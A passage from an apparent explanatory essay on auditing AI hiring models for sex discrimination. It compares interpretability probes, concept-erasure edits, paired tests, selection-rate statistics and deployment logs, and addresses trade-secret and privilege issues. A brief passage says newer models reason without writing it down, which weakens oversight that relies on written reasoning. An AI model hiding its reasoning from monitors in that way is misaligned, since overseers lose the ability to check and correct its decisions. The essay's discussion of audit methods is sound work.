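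Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who see only inputs and outputs miss too much. They want auditors to have access to a model's internals and to information about how the developer built and tested it. Such access would have revealed the other 19 probes.

The expert also needs to know applicants' race and sex. Employers may have this from voluntary forms, but some will have to estimate it from names and addresses. Errors in these estimates make disparities look smaller. With two groups of equal size, estimates that are right 80% of the time shrink the measured gap in selection rates to

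(2 × 0.8 − 1) × true gap = 0.6 × true gap

if the errors have nothing to do with the decisions. A true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6. The same errors would flatter the company's probe results, because even a probe that identified every applicant's group correctly would seem to be right only 80% of the time.

The usual objection to giving an opponent the weights is that they are trade secrets. Courts have long dealt with similar objections to disclosing source code. They can issue a protective order that limits access to named experts, who examine the material on a secure computer and may use it only for the case. Vendors could also keep the weights on their own machines and let the expert run agreed experiments remotely. That protects the secret, but the expert has to trust that the machine is running the right model.

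Privilege is harder to overcome, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley* found when they asked for Workday's bias tests. But it doesn't stop the applicant's expert from running new tests on the model.

An employer that rents a closed model, such as one from OpenAI or Anthropic, can usually only send text to the vendor and receive text back, so it can't make an internal edit or check one that the vendor claims to have made. Its contract may give it no right to the weights, so the applicant would have to seek them from the vendor. If the vendor supplied a certificate that its model ignores sex, the employer would still need a witness who could explain the tests behind it, and those tests might not have used the employer's instructions. The employer can still run paired tests and count its interviews, but if it wants to rely on an internal edit, it may have to switch to an open-weight model.

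### A set of tests

No single test covers everything the company wants to prove. The table lists tests a court or auditor could ask for and the strongest conclusion each could support if the company passed.

| Test | What the company would hand over | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and nonlinear probes at every layer | The accuracy of every probe, on applicants the engineers had not used to fit the edit | These probes could not recover sex from the activations. |
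| Paired tests with explicit cues (names, pronouns) and indirect ones (colleges, clubs) | The share of pairs with different decisions, and which group each difference favoured | Changing these cues rarely changes a decision on applications like these. |
| Random-direction controls | Decisions after deleting the same number of random directions, with changes of the same size | The effect comes from the chosen direction, not from general damage. |
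| Selection rates on real applicants | Counts by race, sex and stage of hiring, with margins of error | The process selected these groups at these rates in this period. |
| Accuracy before and after the edit | How well each version's scores predict performance in the job | The edit did not make the model noticeably worse at its task. |
| Deployment record | Logs that link the tested model, edit and settings to each decision | The tested system made the disputed decision. |

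The company should write down its samples and pass marks before seeing any results, and someone other than the engineers who designed the edit should choose the applications. Both steps would make it much harder to report only the best of 20 probes.

The samples also have to be large enough to detect small differences. If none of 300 pairs produces a different decision, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a pool of 20,000 applicants, that would be 200 people. With 3,000 unchanged pairs, the upper limit falls to about 0.1%, or 20 people. For selection rates, if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 40% of each get an interview, the margin of error on the gap is about 4.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 4,600 applicants of each sex.

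Paired tests and random controls matter most for disparate treatment, while selection rates and accuracy matter most for disparate impact. The expert can use the probes mainly to decide where to look for a problem.

A deployment record can easily fail to show whether Karvonen and Marks's edit was on. Engineers often identify a model by its hash, a short code that is computed from a file and almost certainly changes if the file does. But the edit doesn't change the stored model, so the hash of the weights would be the same with the edit on or off. The company would also have to record the hash of the edit and its code, and show that the code ran.

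Rerunning a sample of old applications through the tested system can easily miss decisions made without the edit. Suppose the edit was off for 1% of decisions and would have changed one in ten of them. Only one application in 1,000 would then give a different answer, and an expert who reran 500 at random would have about a 61% chance of finding none. A better check would be to have the system log each applicant's position along the direction for sex after the edit. Affine editing should leave everyone at the same neutral value, so any other value in the log would show that the edit had missed that decision.

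In a memorandum of December 3, 2026, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did and of the human instructions and decisions around it, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026). The memorandum creates no new legal duty and doesn't concern private discrimination suits. It also discusses arrangements under which a vendor doesn't store the text that customers send or the model's answers. An employer with such an arrangement might be unable to show what the model received from the rejected applicant unless it kept its own copies.

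### How far researchers trust these methods

Developers of these tools have become less ambitious about explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up that aim in favour of methods that solve specific problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn activations into text, but the team doesn't yet trust these tools enough to make them the main safeguard.

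The translation tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built is the most relevant to discrimination, because it can reveal that a model has inferred a user's gender from context. One network describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a court should be wary of a description alone. The descriptions did become more informative as training went on, and the researchers confirmed their main case studies with other methods. An expert could use such a tool to discover that a model has inferred an applicant's sex, then test whether that inference affects the decision.

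Researchers disagree somewhat about the longer term. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories and universities, argued that the field's methods still needed conceptual and practical improvements. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful. He thinks researchers were wrong to conclude that networks mix unrelated concepts arbitrarily. He also thinks they can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. In one improved image model, he found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. If he is right, an expert could find a model's signals for sex more easily, but would still have to show that the list of signals was complete and that none of the signals changed a decision.

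### The case for relying on outcomes alone

All this gives a court a reason to ignore the model's internals and look only at its decisions. Counting how many men and women get interviews requires no access to the weights, and a jury can understand the result. The count reflects the effects of the whole process, including a later layer that rebuilt the signal, a server without the edit, or a recruiter who prefers men. The company can repeat the count after each update.

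Lindsey reports growing concern that people will miss problems if they rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This is a good reason to distrust a model's explanation of why it rejected somebody, but a weaker reason to distrust a count of whom it rejected, because the count doesn't depend on any explanation.

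Outcome data also have limits. A small employer may need years to collect enough applications, especially for groups such as disabled women over 50. A difference in selection rates doesn't show whether the model used sex or a lawful qualification, and individual decisions can depend on sex even when the rates are equal. Paired tests can provide much of this missing information, but only for the cues that somebody thought to change.

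An auditor with a limited budget should therefore count the interviews and run paired tests before asking for the activations. Looking inside the model is worth the extra cost when those results leave a question unanswered, such as which combination of phrases in a résumé reduces women's chances of getting an interview.
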